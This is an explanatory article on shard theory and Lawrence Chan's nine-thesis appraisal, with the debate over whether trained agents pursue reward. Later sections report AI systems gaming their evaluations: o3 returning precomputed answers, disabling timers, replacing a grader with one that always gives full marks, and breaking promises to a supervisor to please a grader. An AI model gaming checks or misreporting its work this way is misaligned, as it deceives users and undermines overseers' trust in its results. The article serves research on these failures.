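# Lawrence Chan's "Shard Theory in Nine Theses": the claims, his appraisal and the replies

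## What shard theory is, and how Chan came to restate it

Shard theory is a research program in AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems pursue what people intend. Quintin Pope and Alex Turner started it in 2022 to work out how training gives an agent, whether a person or a neural network, its values. Their central claim was that reinforcement learning, a kind of training in which actions followed by reward become more likely, leaves an agent with many separate influences on its decisions, each active only in certain situations. They called these influences shards. They did not expect training to produce an agent that mainly wants to collect as much reward as possible.

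That December, Lawrence Chan (2022) summarized the program in nine claims in *Shard Theory in Nine Theses* and gave his opinion of each. Chan, who posts as LawrenceC, worked on AI safety but was not part of the group around Pope and Turner.

### The baby and the juice

In "The shard theory of human values", Pope and Turner's running example is a baby who likes juice. The post is one of twelve in the series *Shard Theory* (Pope, Turner and colleagues, 2022). The baby flails about and, more or less by luck, gets juice in its mouth. Sugar on its tongue activates circuitry specified by the genome. That circuitry strengthens whatever the brain was doing just beforehand, so a similar sight later prompts a similar movement.

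The reward function is the rule that assigns a number to what an agent does in training. For an AI system, programmers write the rule or people score the system's behavior by hand. For the baby, the rule is something like "sugar on the tongue counts for a lot". This rule is very simple and includes nothing about pouches, refrigerators or parents, yet the child soon deals competently with all of them.

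How that happens depends on credit assignment, the step that picks out which computations a reward will strengthen. David Udell (2022), in *Shard Theory*, an overview of the program, tells the same story with a lollipop as the reward. He suggests that the brain might use a crude method, strengthening every computation that ran in the last thirty seconds and was not running just before. This would also strengthen many random twitches, but twitches do not reliably lead to the next lollipop, so they gain little over time. Useful computations keep gaining strength and begin to link up. If crying brings the lollipop within reach, and reaching brings it to the mouth, both grow stronger. Udell thinks a typical shard is a chain of many such computations.

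After enough of this, the baby has a policy, a learned mapping from what it observes to what it does. It also has a world model, an internal representation of how the world works, which it learns largely by predicting what it will see and hear next. The world model represents juice as something distinct from a sweet taste. Part of the policy is now what Pope and Turner call a juice-shard, a computation that activates in situations like those where the baby has had juice before and pushes its decisions toward drinking some. In general, a shard is a computation that was formed by past reinforcement and influences decisions only in certain contexts.

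The baby will have other shards, for playing with toys or getting adults' attention, and they favor different actions. Pope and Turner therefore assume a planner, the part of an agent that turns competing influences into a plan of action. They say that shards "bid" for plans and "care" about things, which are figures of speech for what pieces of a network compute. These terms make the simplest shards sound much more sophisticated than they are, since Udell describes those as fixed sequences of movement that a particular sight triggers.

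Adults have shards too. A summary from the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI) at the University of California, Berkeley, *The Shard Theory of Human Values*, gives the example of someone who tells a joke and sees a friend smile. The smile triggers reward, which strengthens the thoughts that led to the joke. This creates a "friendship-shard" that inclines the person toward the friend's company when the friend is nearby.

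Alignment researchers commonly split their problem into outer and inner alignment, and the juice example illustrates both. Outer alignment means devising an objective that captures what people want. An engineer who wants a robot infant to seek nourishment but rewards it for the taste of sugar has failed at this, because sweetened water would score as well as a meal. Inner alignment means getting the trained agent to pursue the objective its makers gave it. This fails if the robot learns to seek juice pouches themselves, and keeps skilfully collecting them in a house where every pouch is empty. Researchers call this goal misgeneralization, in which an agent competently pursues, in new situations, a goal other than the one its makers intended in training.

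### Why the program started from people

In an interview with Filan (2023) on the podcast AXRP, Pope gave two reasons for studying how humans form values. The modest one is that anyone who wants AI systems to respect human values should know what those values are and how they arise. The ambitious one is that the best way to align an AI may be to have it form values through the same process as people.

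Pope compared this to copying a painting. A photograph gets every pixel right, while a person painting a copy will do worse on the pixels but will partly reproduce things the photographer never thought of, such as the texture of the brushwork or the smell of the paint. Pope argued that human values also have aspects no one has thought to list, so repeating the process that produced them is safer than specifying the result. Filan objected that good cameras are much easier to come by than good painters, and that engineers have finer control over what they can measure. Pope agreed that the analogy fails there, but answered that nothing besides deep learning currently works well enough to serve as the camera.

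That answer depends on the assumption that human learning and deep learning are the same kind of process. Pope said he was comfortable with this because he thinks both work mainly by prediction, with some reinforcement added. It is still a large assumption, and several of the nine theses depend on it.

He also told Filan what he means by "values", which the written posts can leave unclear to newcomers. One part is a bias in which plans come to mind. For example, people thinking about how to get someone's mother out of a burning building imagine firefighters first, and do not imagine an explosion that throws her corpse out. The other part is the ability to compare plans or outcomes and prefer one.

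### The authors and the posts

Pope was a PhD student at Oregon State University, where he applied language-processing techniques to taxonomic and metagenomic data. Turner was a postdoctoral researcher at CHAI. The group around them was called Team Shard, and Udell wrote the overview as part of the team's research at SERI MATS, a program that trains new alignment researchers.

Chan was outside the shard theory program but had ties to people in it. According to MATS's biographical page *Lawrence Chan*, he worked on adversarial training and neural network interpretability at Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, until January 2023, when he moved to ARC Evals (now METR), which evaluates large language models. He was also a doctoral student at Berkeley, and METR's page, *Lawrence Chan*, lists him at CHAI, the center where Turner was a postdoc. Chan thanked Turner for several conversations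 about shard theory. Charles Foster, who co-wrote the *Shard Theory* series with three others, gave him substantial feedback. So people inside the program had some chance to correct him, though the wording of the nine theses is Chan's.

Chan worked mainly from three posts. Turner's "Reward is not the optimization target" argues that reward strengthens whatever computations led to it, and that trained agents will not generally come to value reward for its own sake. Chan calls it probably the first real shard theory post, although four others precede it in the series. Udell's overview, from August 2022, introduced the research program under the name "shard theory" and set out its terms. Pope and Turner's "The shard theory of human values" then applied the idea to people, using three assumptions about the brain. Chan also drew on later posts by Turner and several critical ones, including an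 essay in which Geoffrey Miller argues that the heritability of many human values contradicts the theory.

The shard theorists were fairly guarded at this stage. Udell thought the attempt would probably fail, and said the theory could not explain why people get better at learning from their mistakes over a lifetime, even though their reward circuitry should be no better than it was at birth. Udell still argued for carrying on, because rival accounts of learned values also had little support and a true theory of this kind would allow steady, partial progress. An AI with some human values among many alien ones would still be worth much more than an AI with none.

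### What Chan set out to do

Chan thought the existing introductions were long-winded and aimed at beginners. He wrote for readers with a background in machine learning, and for each thesis he tried to explain what was new and how it should change their expectations.

Chan warned that he was not on Team Shard and was "probably misrepresenting" its beliefs in a few places. He was mainly explaining the claims, not defending them, so he asked readers not to hold a missing justification against the team. He also described shard theory as unfinished work whose claims its authors would likely revise. A weak argument in the post may mean only that Chan left out a stronger one.

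In short paraphrase, the nine theses are these:

1. Agents are best understood as collections of shards.
2. Shards mostly concern things in the agent's world model, such as juice, and seldom raw sensations or reward itself.
3. Active shards bid for plans, in ways that reinforcement learning has shaped.
4. The reward function is a poor guide to what a trained agent is actually optimizing for.
5. Agentic shards, which pursue a specific goal strategically in all contexts, end up in control of the agent.
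6. An agent's final values depend heavily on the order and accidents of its training, and relatively little on the design of its network.
7. People can reliably shape those final values by changing which rewards the agent gets and when.
8. Alignment researchers need not count goal misgeneralization as a problem.
9. Humans, too, come by their values in roughly the way shard theory describes.

Theses 1, 2, 3 and 5 describe the inside of an agent. They all depend on shards being a sensible unit. Without such a unit, claims about what shards attach to, how they influence plans and which of them prevail would not be about anything.

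Thesis 4, on reward, follows fairly directly from that picture. If a shard attached to juice drives the baby's choices, the reward the baby collects is a by-product. But someone can accept a version of Thesis 4 without believing in shards. As Chan notes, few researchers dispute that a trained agent may fail to optimize its reward function. Shard theorists go further and expect agents to depart so far from optimizing reward that "reward maximizer" is the wrong description from the start.

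The claims about how values form, Theses 6, 7 and 9, fit together less well. Chan points out that path dependence (the first half of Thesis 6) does not guarantee the control claimed in Thesis 7, because values might depend on an agent's history too chaotically for anyone to steer them. His explanation of Thesis 8 is milder than its heading. He says that designers who understand value formation well enough can let a flawed reward function and an agent's departures from it cancel out, and need not treat inner alignment as a separate problem. This requires reliable control over the agent's values, because without it a gap between those values and the reward is as worrying as ever.

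Thesis 9, which is about humans, is the easiest to drop while keeping the others. AI training starts from something much closer to a blank slate than an infant's brain is, so shard theory could be right about AI systems and wrong about people. Chan thought the program would still lose much of its credibility if it were wrong about people, since humans inspired it. That would also undercut Pope's reason for studying babies.

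### Chan's attitude, and how readers took the post

Chan wrote that he broadly sympathized with many of the intuitions behind shard theory, especially the call for more detailed models of what goes on inside an agent. But he had reservations about all nine theses, though some of these reservations were matters of degree. His overall assessment gave the most weight to Team Shard's ambition. The team had proposed a new approach to alignment and made substantive progress within months, and he hoped its members would prove his reservations "entirely misguided". He asked them for a precise definition of a shard, more engagement with psychology, neuroscience and genetics, and experiments on small neural networks.

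A commenter in a later LessWrong thread about shard theory summed up the post as "fairly skeptical", which is a fair description of Chan's objections but leaves out his warmth toward the theory.

Chan published the post on the forum LessWrong, where it drew 150 points and 30 comments. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, who had already published objections to one of Turner's shard theory proposals, offered Chan a $3,000 prize for the quality of the summary, not for the theory. His suggested improvements included a one-sentence version of each thesis at the top, which Chan added, and a list of "security assumptions", by which Soares meant conditions that a plan critically depends on, such as an AI's inability to tell training from deployment.

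Turner replied at length in the comments, mainly to dispute Chan's reasons for expecting trained agents to care about reward. People whose models of the mind Chan had contrasted with shard theory also corrected him. Steven Byrnes, who works on brain-like AI, thought Chan had muddled what Byrnes's model treats as innate, and Chan added a link to the correction. Another commenter, who had written a series of posts on "subagents", pointed out that his own model already included parts that are mostly inactive and parts that follow habits without planning. Chan conceded that he should have read those posts first, and that they had more in common with shard theory than he had acknowledged.

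## Theses 1, 2, 3 and 5: whether agents are made of shards

Chan explained what Thesis 1 rules out by comparing an agent made of shards with three other pictures of an agent trained by reinforcement learning.

### Shards and their rivals

A rational agent, in Chan's sense, has a single utility function, which assigns a number to every outcome, and searches for the actions that lead to the highest number. It would weigh juice against an adult's company and stick to its choice, but a baby made of shards may reach for the juice, turn to the adult and then turn back to the juice, because seeing each one activates a different shard.

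On AXRP, Filan gave the example of adults who want to stay fit and sometimes keep Oreos away from themselves. Pope thought shards explained this well. An agent that placed fixed values on eating Oreos and on fitness would balance the two and gain nothing by hiding the cookies. Hiding them makes sense if seeing a cookie activates influences that are otherwise inactive, because someone thinking about health with no cookie around can then plan to avoid triggering them.

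Filan objected that abstract principles also guide people's choices when the food is in plain view. Filan, a vegan, turns down the meat dishes on a menu for that reason. Pope called this unusual, but said that a person's own thoughts can be the context that activates a shard. This answer makes the theory fit Filan's case, but if any state of mind can serve as a context, consistent behavior no longer counts against the theory, and it becomes hard to say what evidence would.

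Subagent models divide an agent into several smaller agents, each with its own utility function. Chan said shards differ in that they need not be even roughly rational and are all learned, while evolution may have built in some of a subagent's desires. Kaj Sotala commented that his own subagent model already included parts that follow habits. He added that these parts submit competing bids to a mechanism that picks a winner, partly based on past reinforcement. Chan's only remaining objection was to the name, since "agent" suggests a goal. Sotala had drifted toward "subsystems" and "parts" for the same reason. Chan's contrast therefore applies to the more formal subagent models, in which every part maximizes something.

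Byrnes's learning and steering model divides the brain into a large subsystem that learns from scratch and a small, mostly hard-coded subsystem that steers it. Chan wrote that shard theorists allow only rewards, learning algorithms and a few reactions to be hard-coded, whereas Byrnes also treats complex drives such as disgust as hard-coded. Byrnes replied that he more or less accepts the same restriction. He thinks the genome supplies the physical reaction of disgust, but people learn the concept and, except for some tastes and smells, what triggers the reaction.

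The rational agent model is therefore the only rival that plainly conflicts with Thesis 1. One critic on LessWrong thought even this contrast was not new, because many machine learning researchers already assume that neural networks are just sets of heuristics. Turner replied that people who say this usually imagine an ensemble of shallow statistical rules, whereas shard theorists are interested in how heuristics connect during training and eventually produce intelligence.

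### Concepts and bids

According to Thesis 2, most shards attach to concepts in the agent's world model, though some may still seek or avoid a particular sensation. Pope and Turner illustrate how this could happen with a baby that already grabs any juice it sees. Its early world model represents some juice as being behind it, and the baby happens to turn around, sees the juice and drinks it. Reward strengthens the turn as well as the grab, so the baby becomes more likely to turn around whenever its world model places juice behind it, even though it cannot see the juice. Chan largely agreed with this. He believes that capable agents generally have world models and that processes like reinforcement learning shape what goes on inside them.

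The baby also needs a planner. Pope and Turner think it learns a crude one the same way, as reward strengthens small pieces of planning, such as making a movement that the world model predicts will bring a juice pouch into view. They also expect training to remove most flip-flopping between the juice and a friendly adult. Chan used such flip-flopping to tell shards from a rational agent, so a practiced agent may be harder to tell apart from a rational one.

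Under Thesis 3, shards influence the planner through bids. If recalling a drink of juice has tended to make the planner choose plans with juice in them, reinforcement will shape the juice-shard to bring up that memory at opportune moments. The shard is no more likely to draw the planner's attention to a pouch, if that has never happened before, than to do anything else at random. By default, a shard repeats what has worked and does not search for good ways to sway the planner.

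Chan found no specific claims about what form bids take, how the planner works, how much weight each shard has or how the bids combine into an action. These details would greatly affect behavior. If the strongest bid wins, a weak shard has no effect until its bid becomes the strongest, but if the planner adds bids together, several weak shards can outweigh a strong one.

A reader of Pope and Turner's post pointed out a similar theory in neuroscience that does include a rule for choosing between bids. In Stephan Guyenet's account of the lamprey, a parasitic fish, separate brain regions for fleeing, mating and tracking prey send bids to a structure called the striatum, which lets the strongest through and blocks the rest. When Filan asked Pope in 2023 whether the same shard can both suggest plans and judge them, Pope said there was no evidence favoring one answer over another. Chan assessed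 Theses 1 to 3 together and gave no separate verdict on bidding.

### Whether one shard takes over

Thesis 5 is about agentic shards, which pursue a specific goal strategically in all contexts. Chan's example is a person with a "be healthy" shard and a candy shard. The health shard steers the person away from the candy store, so the candy shard never fires and reward never strengthens it, while the health shard keeps gaining strength. Chan adds that regularization, meaning pressure during training toward simpler networks, may speed this up by removing circuits the agent no longer uses.

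He illustrated the effect with a toy model. Each shard outputs a number called a logit, and the agent follows shard *i* with a probability given by the softmax formula:

P(*i*) = e^(logit of *i*) / (sum of e^(logit) over all shards)

Two shards with logits of 1 each have a probability of 0.5. If the agentic shard's logit grows to 3 while the candy shard's stays at 1, the candy shard's probability drops to 1/(1 + e²), or about 0.12. If the agentic shard's logit reaches 6, the candy shard's probability is 1/(1 + e⁵), which is under 0.01. The candy shard loses nearly all its influence even though its own logit hasn't changed. But the toy model leaves out context, because both shards always influence the decision. It cannot represent a candy shard that has no influence for months and then dominates when the person walks past a store.

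Chan agreed that, insofar as shard theory is right, an agent's shards should collectively become more agentic as the agent becomes more coherent. He was unsure whether this would look like a power grab, because the shards might instead merge and reconcile their aims.

Thesis 5 also fits awkwardly with the definition of a shard as a computation that is active only in certain contexts. A shard that steers the agent in every context no longer meets that definition, and the agent looks much like the rational agent that Thesis 1 rejects. In a LessWrong thread that revisited Chan's list, *What should we think about shard theory in light of chain-of-thought agents?*, one participant asked whether the theory was meant to cover only the period before agentic shards take over. Another thought it described current language models fairly well, but expected more intelligent and reflective systems to turn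 into maximizers of some goal. Neither had measurements to support this.

Turner and Pope have given different answers about what shard-based agents eventually become. Wei Dai, a frequent commenter on alignment, asked Turner whether such an agent would become a maximizer of expected utility. Turner said many would, given enough time and the ability to modify themselves. He imagined an agent with one shard that cares about dogs and another that cares about diamonds. If daydreaming about dogs disrupts its work, it ends up with fewer dogs and fewer diamonds, so both shards favor a way of deciding that avoids the conflict. Turner considered this a mild conclusion, because the shards would choose the utility function and would reject any with foreseeably absurd results. Wei Dai still worried that the shards might choose badly, that competition might force them to choose too early, and that a utility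 function that suits an AI's shards might not suit people.

Pope told Filan that he used to expect shards to make every trade that benefited them all, but had come to think this would take too much computation. The agent would have to predict every context it will ever be in, work out which shards would be active there and weight them accordingly. Pope also predicted that future AI systems would keep pursuing different things in different contexts, because a system with one fixed aim would be useless. He mentioned a language model that, after too much training to sound positive, steered conversations toward wedding parties. Filan replied that bringing any conversation around to weddings takes flexible thinking. That is a good objection, since a system can pursue a fixed goal in very adaptable ways.

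The critic who found nothing new in shard theory also complained that its supporters were ignoring the most interesting question, which is how rational agents emerge from collections of shards. Pope and Turner had written that most shards are optimizers only to the extent that a thermostat is. The critic wanted an account of the range from heuristic to agent, including how an ordinary concern for other people's welfare can grow into a strict utilitarian outlook. Another commenter liked the theory better but saw the same gap. The theory begins with simple rules like "if a diamond is nearby, go to it" and ends with shards that negotiate like rational agents, but it says little about the stages in between, so how heuristics turn into an agent is still unexplained for each shard.

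Turner denied ignoring the question and said he had written about it once in some detail, but he agreed that there was a substantial gap. He said he had burned out before getting past introductory material. Some people told him that everyone already knew all this, and he felt he was failing to convey many of his intuitions. Theory had also come to seem less urgent because he had not yet confirmed that real systems develop several situational shards at all, so he turned to experiments.

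### Looking for shards in a maze

Chan had asked for experiments too, along with a formal definition. He was not convinced that shards are the right unit of analysis, partly because he did not know how to identify one in a neural network or in himself. In the comments, he found it obvious and uninformative that an agent's policy consists of many fragments, since one can break up a rational agent's policy in the same way. The distinctive claim is that each shard cares about something in particular, such as juice or candy, and this did not match his own experience. An experiment that supports shard theory over its rivals therefore has to show more than behavior that varies with the situation.

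He suggested starting with small game-playing agents, such as the one in the CoinRun experiment that learned to run to the right instead of seeking the coin. Researchers could find the circuit responsible for running right and then examine saved copies of the network from earlier in training to see how that circuit developed.

In *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023) studied a closely related agent. Turner, the senior researcher, said he had proposed the project to make shard theory more precise. The network controls a mouse in randomly generated mazes. During training, the cheese was always in the 5×5 block of squares at the top right. When the cheese could be anywhere in the maze, the mouse sometimes went to it and sometimes headed for the top-right corner.

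The team first tested whether the mouse's choice depended on the situation in a regular way. They collected about 5,000 mazes with a decision square, where the routes to the cheese and the corner separate. They tried to predict whether the mouse would get the cheese from three distances: the straight line from cheese to corner, the straight line from decision square to cheese, and the number of steps from decision square to cheese. The predictions were right 82.4% of the time, compared with 71.4% for always guessing that it would.

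The researchers then looked inside the network, which has 128 channels about halfway through. Each channel is a 16×16 grid of numbers that corresponds roughly to the layout of the maze. In 11 of these channels, high values marked the position of the cheese. The researchers replaced the values in those 11 channels with values from a different maze. This changed the mouse's most likely move at the decision square in 40% of cases when the cheese was somewhere else in the second maze, but in only 11% when it was in the same place.

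They could redirect the mouse by setting one of the 32,768 numbers at that stage of the network to a high value. The mouse then often headed for the matching part of the maze and ignored the real cheese. This worked best for squares near the path to the top-right corner. Moving the cheese itself was more effective than editing all 11 channels, so the network probably has other circuits that track the cheese.

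Turner concluded that the team had looked for shards "and (I think) found them". He explained in *Predictions for shard theory mechanistic interpretability results* that each member had recorded predictions during the project, which at least guarded against hindsight. He had expected the mouse to go to the top-right block and then search for cheese, because reward had most strengthened cheese-seeking there.

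The edits to the network are weaker evidence for shards than they seem, because a mouse that pursued only cheese would also need to represent where the cheese is, and editing that representation would redirect it in the same way. The researchers also found circuits for only one of the two apparent goals, the cheese. The case for shards depends more on how the mouse's priorities change with the situation.

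Peli Grietzer and Alex Turner examined those shifts more closely in a follow-up post. A simple rational agent might assign fixed values to the cheese and the corner, and discount each only by the number of steps needed to reach it. But straight-line distances also seemed to affect the mouse, even though it cannot walk through walls. The evidence was strong for the distance between cheese and corner but weak for the distance between mouse and cheese, which added nothing to the predictions in a second batch of 10,000 runs. Grietzer and Turner called their statistics non-rigorous and sketched a more elaborate utility function that might still explain the two strongest effects. They doubted it would work but had not tested it.

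A commenter on that post argued that the network was too weak to show how smarter agents make decisions. The commenter expected that a better learning algorithm, or slightly more varied training, would produce a mouse that nearly always finds the cheese. Turner answered that the mouse already got the cheese in almost every training episode, and that so did a network with a quarter as many channels per layer. Mice trained with cheese anywhere in a 15×15 block still sometimes went to the corner. But Turner granted that scattering the training cheese over 25 random squares might well produce something closer to a pure cheese-seeker. If so, the mouse's mixed goals may come more from its narrow training than from a general tendency of learned agents.

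A later independent study of the same network, *Exploring Shard-like Behavior*, used mazes without walls. Adding cheese changed the mouse's direction only near the cheese. The author expected the later layers to carry no trace of distant cheese, but a simple classifier could detect it from every layer, with perfect accuracy in most of them. Information about the cheese is therefore present wherever the cheese is, but affects the mouse's movement only when the cheese is close, as expected if shards activate contextually. The evidence for the other supposed shard, which steers the mouse towards the top-right corner, is less clear. With no cheese in the maze, the mouse headed for that corner only when it was near an edge or another corner, and moved more or less arbitrarily in the middle. These results are correlations from one network in situations far from its training, and the author regards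 the mechanistic definition of a shard as an open question.

Together, the maze studies provide reasonable evidence that cheese influences this network's decisions in a context-dependent way. They provide much less evidence for the remaining part of the definition, that past reinforcement formed the computation, because the researchers studied already trained networks and did not trace which rewards had produced the cheese-tracking channels.

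Jacob Drori's 2025 proposal, *Operationalizing the definition of a shard*, starts from that part. Each step of reinforcement learning changes the network's parameters a little, and each change can be treated as a vector. Drori suggests training a sparse autoencoder on these vectors. This network learns to rebuild each vector by adding a few directions from a large shared set. Changes that use the same direction count as similar reinforcement events, and that direction is the shard.

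Parameter vectors are enormous, so storing enough of them takes a lot of memory, and the autoencoder could be too large to train. It may also be impossible to rebuild the changes from only a few directions. Drori is more hopeful about this last problem, because Mukherjee and colleagues found that reinforcement learning changes large language models very sparsely. Drori proposed the idea for someone else to try. If it worked, researchers could use it to find candidate shards, but they would still have to show that each one cares about something in particular.

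## Theses 4 and 8: what reward does to an agent, and whether goal misgeneralization matters

If shard theory is right, nobody can infer an agent's goals from its reward function. For example, sugar on the tongue rewards the baby, but the baby comes to want juice. Thesis 4 is the general version of this claim, covering all trained agents, and Thesis 8 is a conclusion from it about how to do alignment research. The longest exchange under Chan's post was about Thesis 4.

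### What reward does

Researchers rewarded an agent for reaching a coin in CoinRun, a simple video game. The coin was at the right end of every training level, so an agent that ran right always got it. When the researchers moved the coin, the agent still ran right, a clear case of goal misgeneralization.

CoinRun illustrates the widely accepted point that agents may fail to pursue reward. But more varied levels might have fixed the problem, so CoinRun is weak evidence for Thesis 4, the claim that people should expect this failure.

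In *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022), Turner also compared reward to a chisel. Each reward changes the network a little, and the agent's goals are whatever results from many such changes. This applies to any agent trained by reinforcement learning, including one whose goal ends up being reward, so someone can accept the comparison and still reject Thesis 4.

Turner's argument for Thesis 4 is about which thoughts reward strengthens. Suppose a person presses a reward button whenever a robot puts trash in a can. At those moments the robot's network is mostly processing trash and cans, so the reward strengthens computations about trash. Later the robot learns that the button produces the reward. Because it has no history of acting for the sake of reward, knowing this does not by itself give it a motive to press the button. It also has a reason not to, because pressing the button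 would gradually train it to press buttons instead of picking up trash. Turner thought people avoid addictive drugs for much the same reason. He expected intelligent agents to want reward a little, as some people do, but not as their main motive.

### Chan's selection argument

Chan agreed that agents do not always optimize reward, and that alignment can fail in ways other than an agent exploiting its reward function. But he expected sophisticated AI systems to show behavior like reward hacking, which means getting a high score by cheating.

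He makes a selection argument, inferring what the trained agent will want from what training favors. Reinforcement learning favors agents that get more reward. An agent can get reward by pursuing a proxy that accompanies it, such as the right-hand end of a game level. But as training covers more kinds of task, fewer proxies accompany reward every time. An agent that pursues an imperfect proxy will miss some reward, so training will favor agents that represent reward internally and pursue it directly.

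Chan based this partly on research in which rebalancing the training data and retraining was usually enough to remove many misleading correlations. In CoinRun, the equivalent would be to scatter the coins so that running right no longer works. The agent would then want coins, but still not reward. To stop coins from standing in for reward, training would also have to include tasks without coins, and the tasks would have to keep varying until the successes had little in common except reward.

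Turner had already considered this in *Reward is not the optimization target*. He allowed that if an agent learns to solve mazes and write sonnets, both tasks might strengthen thoughts about reward, while only mazes strengthen thoughts about mazes. But he added that such training just as strongly favors agents that simply do each task well.

Chan summed up his view with a comparison he credited to Rohin Shah, another alignment researcher. Treating reward as the agent's goal is like Newtonian mechanics, a decent first approximation that breaks down in important cases, while the chisel view is like general relativity. Turner's *Inner and outer alignment decompose one hard problem* (2022) reports the comparison with quantum mechanics in place of relativity, and adds Shah's warning that people who use the approximation should be "sharply aware" that it is leaky. Neither version settles whether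 the approximation breaks down for a capable agent trained on many tasks.

### The replies to Chan

Byrnes replied first. He wrote that programmers do not want reward hacking, and that they choose the training method and the network's design. Even if a single training run favors cheating, he argued, they will try to set up the run so that it does not reach the point of cheating.

Chan gave three answers. First, the claim he was disputing was about reinforcement learning in general and did not depend on programmers stopping a run early. Second, programmers who do stop early need another measure to decide when, so they favor agents that score well on the two measures combined. Third, many developers may train and evaluate on the same measure, since training directly for what they care about usually works best.

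A later LessWrong post, *Reward is the optimization target (of capabilities researchers)*, supports Chan's last answer by pointing out that people who develop reinforcement learning methods are trying to build systems that get high reward. Its author guessed that Dreamer, a very general method, would produce a more single-minded cheese-seeker than the mouse in the maze study. Turner replied that he had considered this pressure from researchers and thought it was probably too weak to make agents care about reward.

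Byrnes also objected that no real training run tries everything. He has avoided cocaine all his life because he knows he would get addicted. An AI might similarly learn to avoid situations that would get it addicted to its own reward, provided its makers keep it out of those situations until it understands the danger. Chan agreed that this could work. He thought reward hacking was quite likely by default but "nowhere near inevitable".

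Chan had called it relatively uncontroversial that strong enough selection for something produces agents that care about similar things. Turner disputed this, first because many goals fit the same feedback. Rewarding an agent for human approval also favors every other goal that would have earned the same rewards so far, including strange ones that differ from approval only next year or in unfamiliar situations. This is a problem for Chan's claim that broad training eliminates the stand-ins, because the training that eliminates "go right" cannot eliminate a goal that differs from reward only in situations that training didn't cover. One could answer that such goals are needlessly complicated and networks are unlikely to learn them. Turner thought that reasonable, but it is an argument about how networks learn, which selection arguments were supposed to make unnecessary.

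He then imagined a gunsmith who understands natural selection but knows no biology. The gunsmith concludes that wolves will evolve sniper rifles because rifles would give them an enormous advantage, but they won't, because no series of mutations leads there. Similarly, agents that pursue reward directly might score highest and still never appear, if training has no path to them. This challenges the last step of Chan's argument, which infers what training will produce from what would score best.

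The starting point, that reinforcement learning favors agents that get more reward, holds only among the behaviors an agent tries, because training updates an agent only on what it did. Turner imagined a glitch in the game StarCraft that awards a million points for an exact sequence of 300 actions. An agent would practically never stumble on that sequence and have it reinforced. Training may therefore favor behavior that is far from the most rewarding possible.

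Turner also rejected Chan's answer about early stopping, because a reward changes the network's parameters throughout training, while a measure used only to decide when to stop never changes them. Programmers can use such a measure to choose among finished networks, but this selection is weak. Choosing the best of twelve runs amounts to log₂ 12, or about 3.6 bits. This is a good reply to Chan's defense against Byrnes, but it doesn't address the selection argument itself.

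Turner's objections show that Chan's conclusion does not follow from selection alone, but not that it is unlikely. One commenter noted that agents trained to get a high score in Atari games generally keep scoring well from new starting positions, so they might well go on maximizing something close to reward after training. In that exchange, Turner estimated a roughly 2–5% chance that agents end up making decisions mainly on the basis of reward or something very close to it, and about a 60% chance that they care about reward for its own sake at least somewhat. So he and Chan disagreed more about how much agents would care about reward than about whether they would care at all.

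### Reward hacking since 2022

Cheating on tests has since become common among language models. Chan co-wrote METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025), which is mainly about OpenAI's reasoning model o3. When METR asked o3 to write a very fast program, it found the correct answer the scoring system had already calculated, returned that instead, and disabled part of the timing. It cheated in every run of one research task, but in only 0.7% of runs across a larger set of software tasks. METR thought the difference might be partly because o3 could see the whole scoring function in the research tasks.

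The model seemed able to recognize that it was cheating. When METR asked it ten times whether one such plan adhered to the user's intention, it answered "no" every time. Telling it not to cheat made little difference. According to METR figures reproduced in the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026), o3 cheated in 80% of runs with the original prompt and in 95% when told to use only methods the task's designer likely intended. METR ran each prompt 20 times, so the increase is three runs.

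There is also evidence that reinforcement learning is partly responsible. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner, 2026) introduces eight settings in which a model can score well by doing something unintended. In one, a customer service agent can avoid bad ratings by not sending the rating link to angry customers. The paper compares four pairs of models from before and after reinforcement learning on reasoning tasks, and finds that the rate of cheating rose by 32% to 170%. Averaged across models, the increase was 301% in coding settings and 43% elsewhere. Some of the increase may reflect greater ability, since the earlier models sometimes could not get far enough in the harder settings to cheat.

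People began asking Turner whether all this meant that reward was the optimization target after all. He answered in a later essay that "reward hacking" covers two things. One is reward optimization, in which an AI tries to increase the reward signal for its own sake, for example by overwriting its reward function. The other is specification gaming, in which it earns reward through an unintended solution, such as hard-coding the answers to a test. He wrote that his 2022 essay was about reward optimization, and that what people have observed is basically all specification gaming. He cited *Sycophancy to Subterfuge*, a 2024 experiment in which Anthropic gradually nudged a Claude model toward rewriting its reward function. The model did so in far fewer than 1% of trials.

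Turner did withdraw one of his arguments. He had thought that reward-seeking could become an agent's main goal only if it developed early in training, when the agent would not yet know about reward. But language models read about reward, and about AIs that pursue it, before reinforcement learning begins, so reward can strengthen thoughts about reward from the start. This matters for the wolves too, because language models may have a path to reward-seeking that the trash robot lacked.

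He still predicted that ordinary reinforcement learning will not produce a reward optimizer. He would count himself wrong if someone published a system that, across diverse tasks, chose getting reward without doing the task over doing the task without getting reward more than 70% of the time. The system must also try to influence the reward signal itself, and the behavior must come from standard training, without instructions or demonstrations that encourage it. A second prediction concerns whether such behavior would still appear if the model had not learned from human writing that AIs chase reward.

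Several commenters doubted that the distinction matters much. One thought that o3 wants to "solve the task" in a sense closer to reward than to what people intend, and that this makes reinforcement learning dangerous for much the same reasons as true reward optimization would. Another pointed out that a deployed model may have no reward signal to overwrite, so the two kinds of AI would usually act alike. A third asked about an AI that was told to make a program fast and overwrote the timer. Someone answered that the timer, like a camera, is an input to the reward function and not part of it. In a harder case from METR's examples, o3 replaced its grading program with one that always gave a perfect score. METR's scores were not used to train o3, but replacing the grader looks a lot like tampering with a reward function.

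The most direct test so far is *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, by Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) at Apollo Research and OpenAI. It tests whether a model acts on its beliefs about the grader, the automated process that scores it in training. The researchers took saved copies of o3 from a reinforcement learning run without safety training and trained them further on invented documents. For one version, the documents described a grader that rewards finishing the task at any cost and company leaders who want honesty. For the other, the documents swapped the grader's and leaders' preferences. Each version then had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool, which it needed to finish the task.

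A copy from late in the run broke the promise 87% of the time if it had learned that the grader rewards finishing, and 9% if it had learned that the grader rewards honesty. An early copy broke it 40% and 24% of the time, respectively. The same trend appeared in trivial coding style choices, such as single or double quotation marks. As the run went on, the model more often followed the grader over users and company leaders, while its choices between users and company leaders changed comparatively little.

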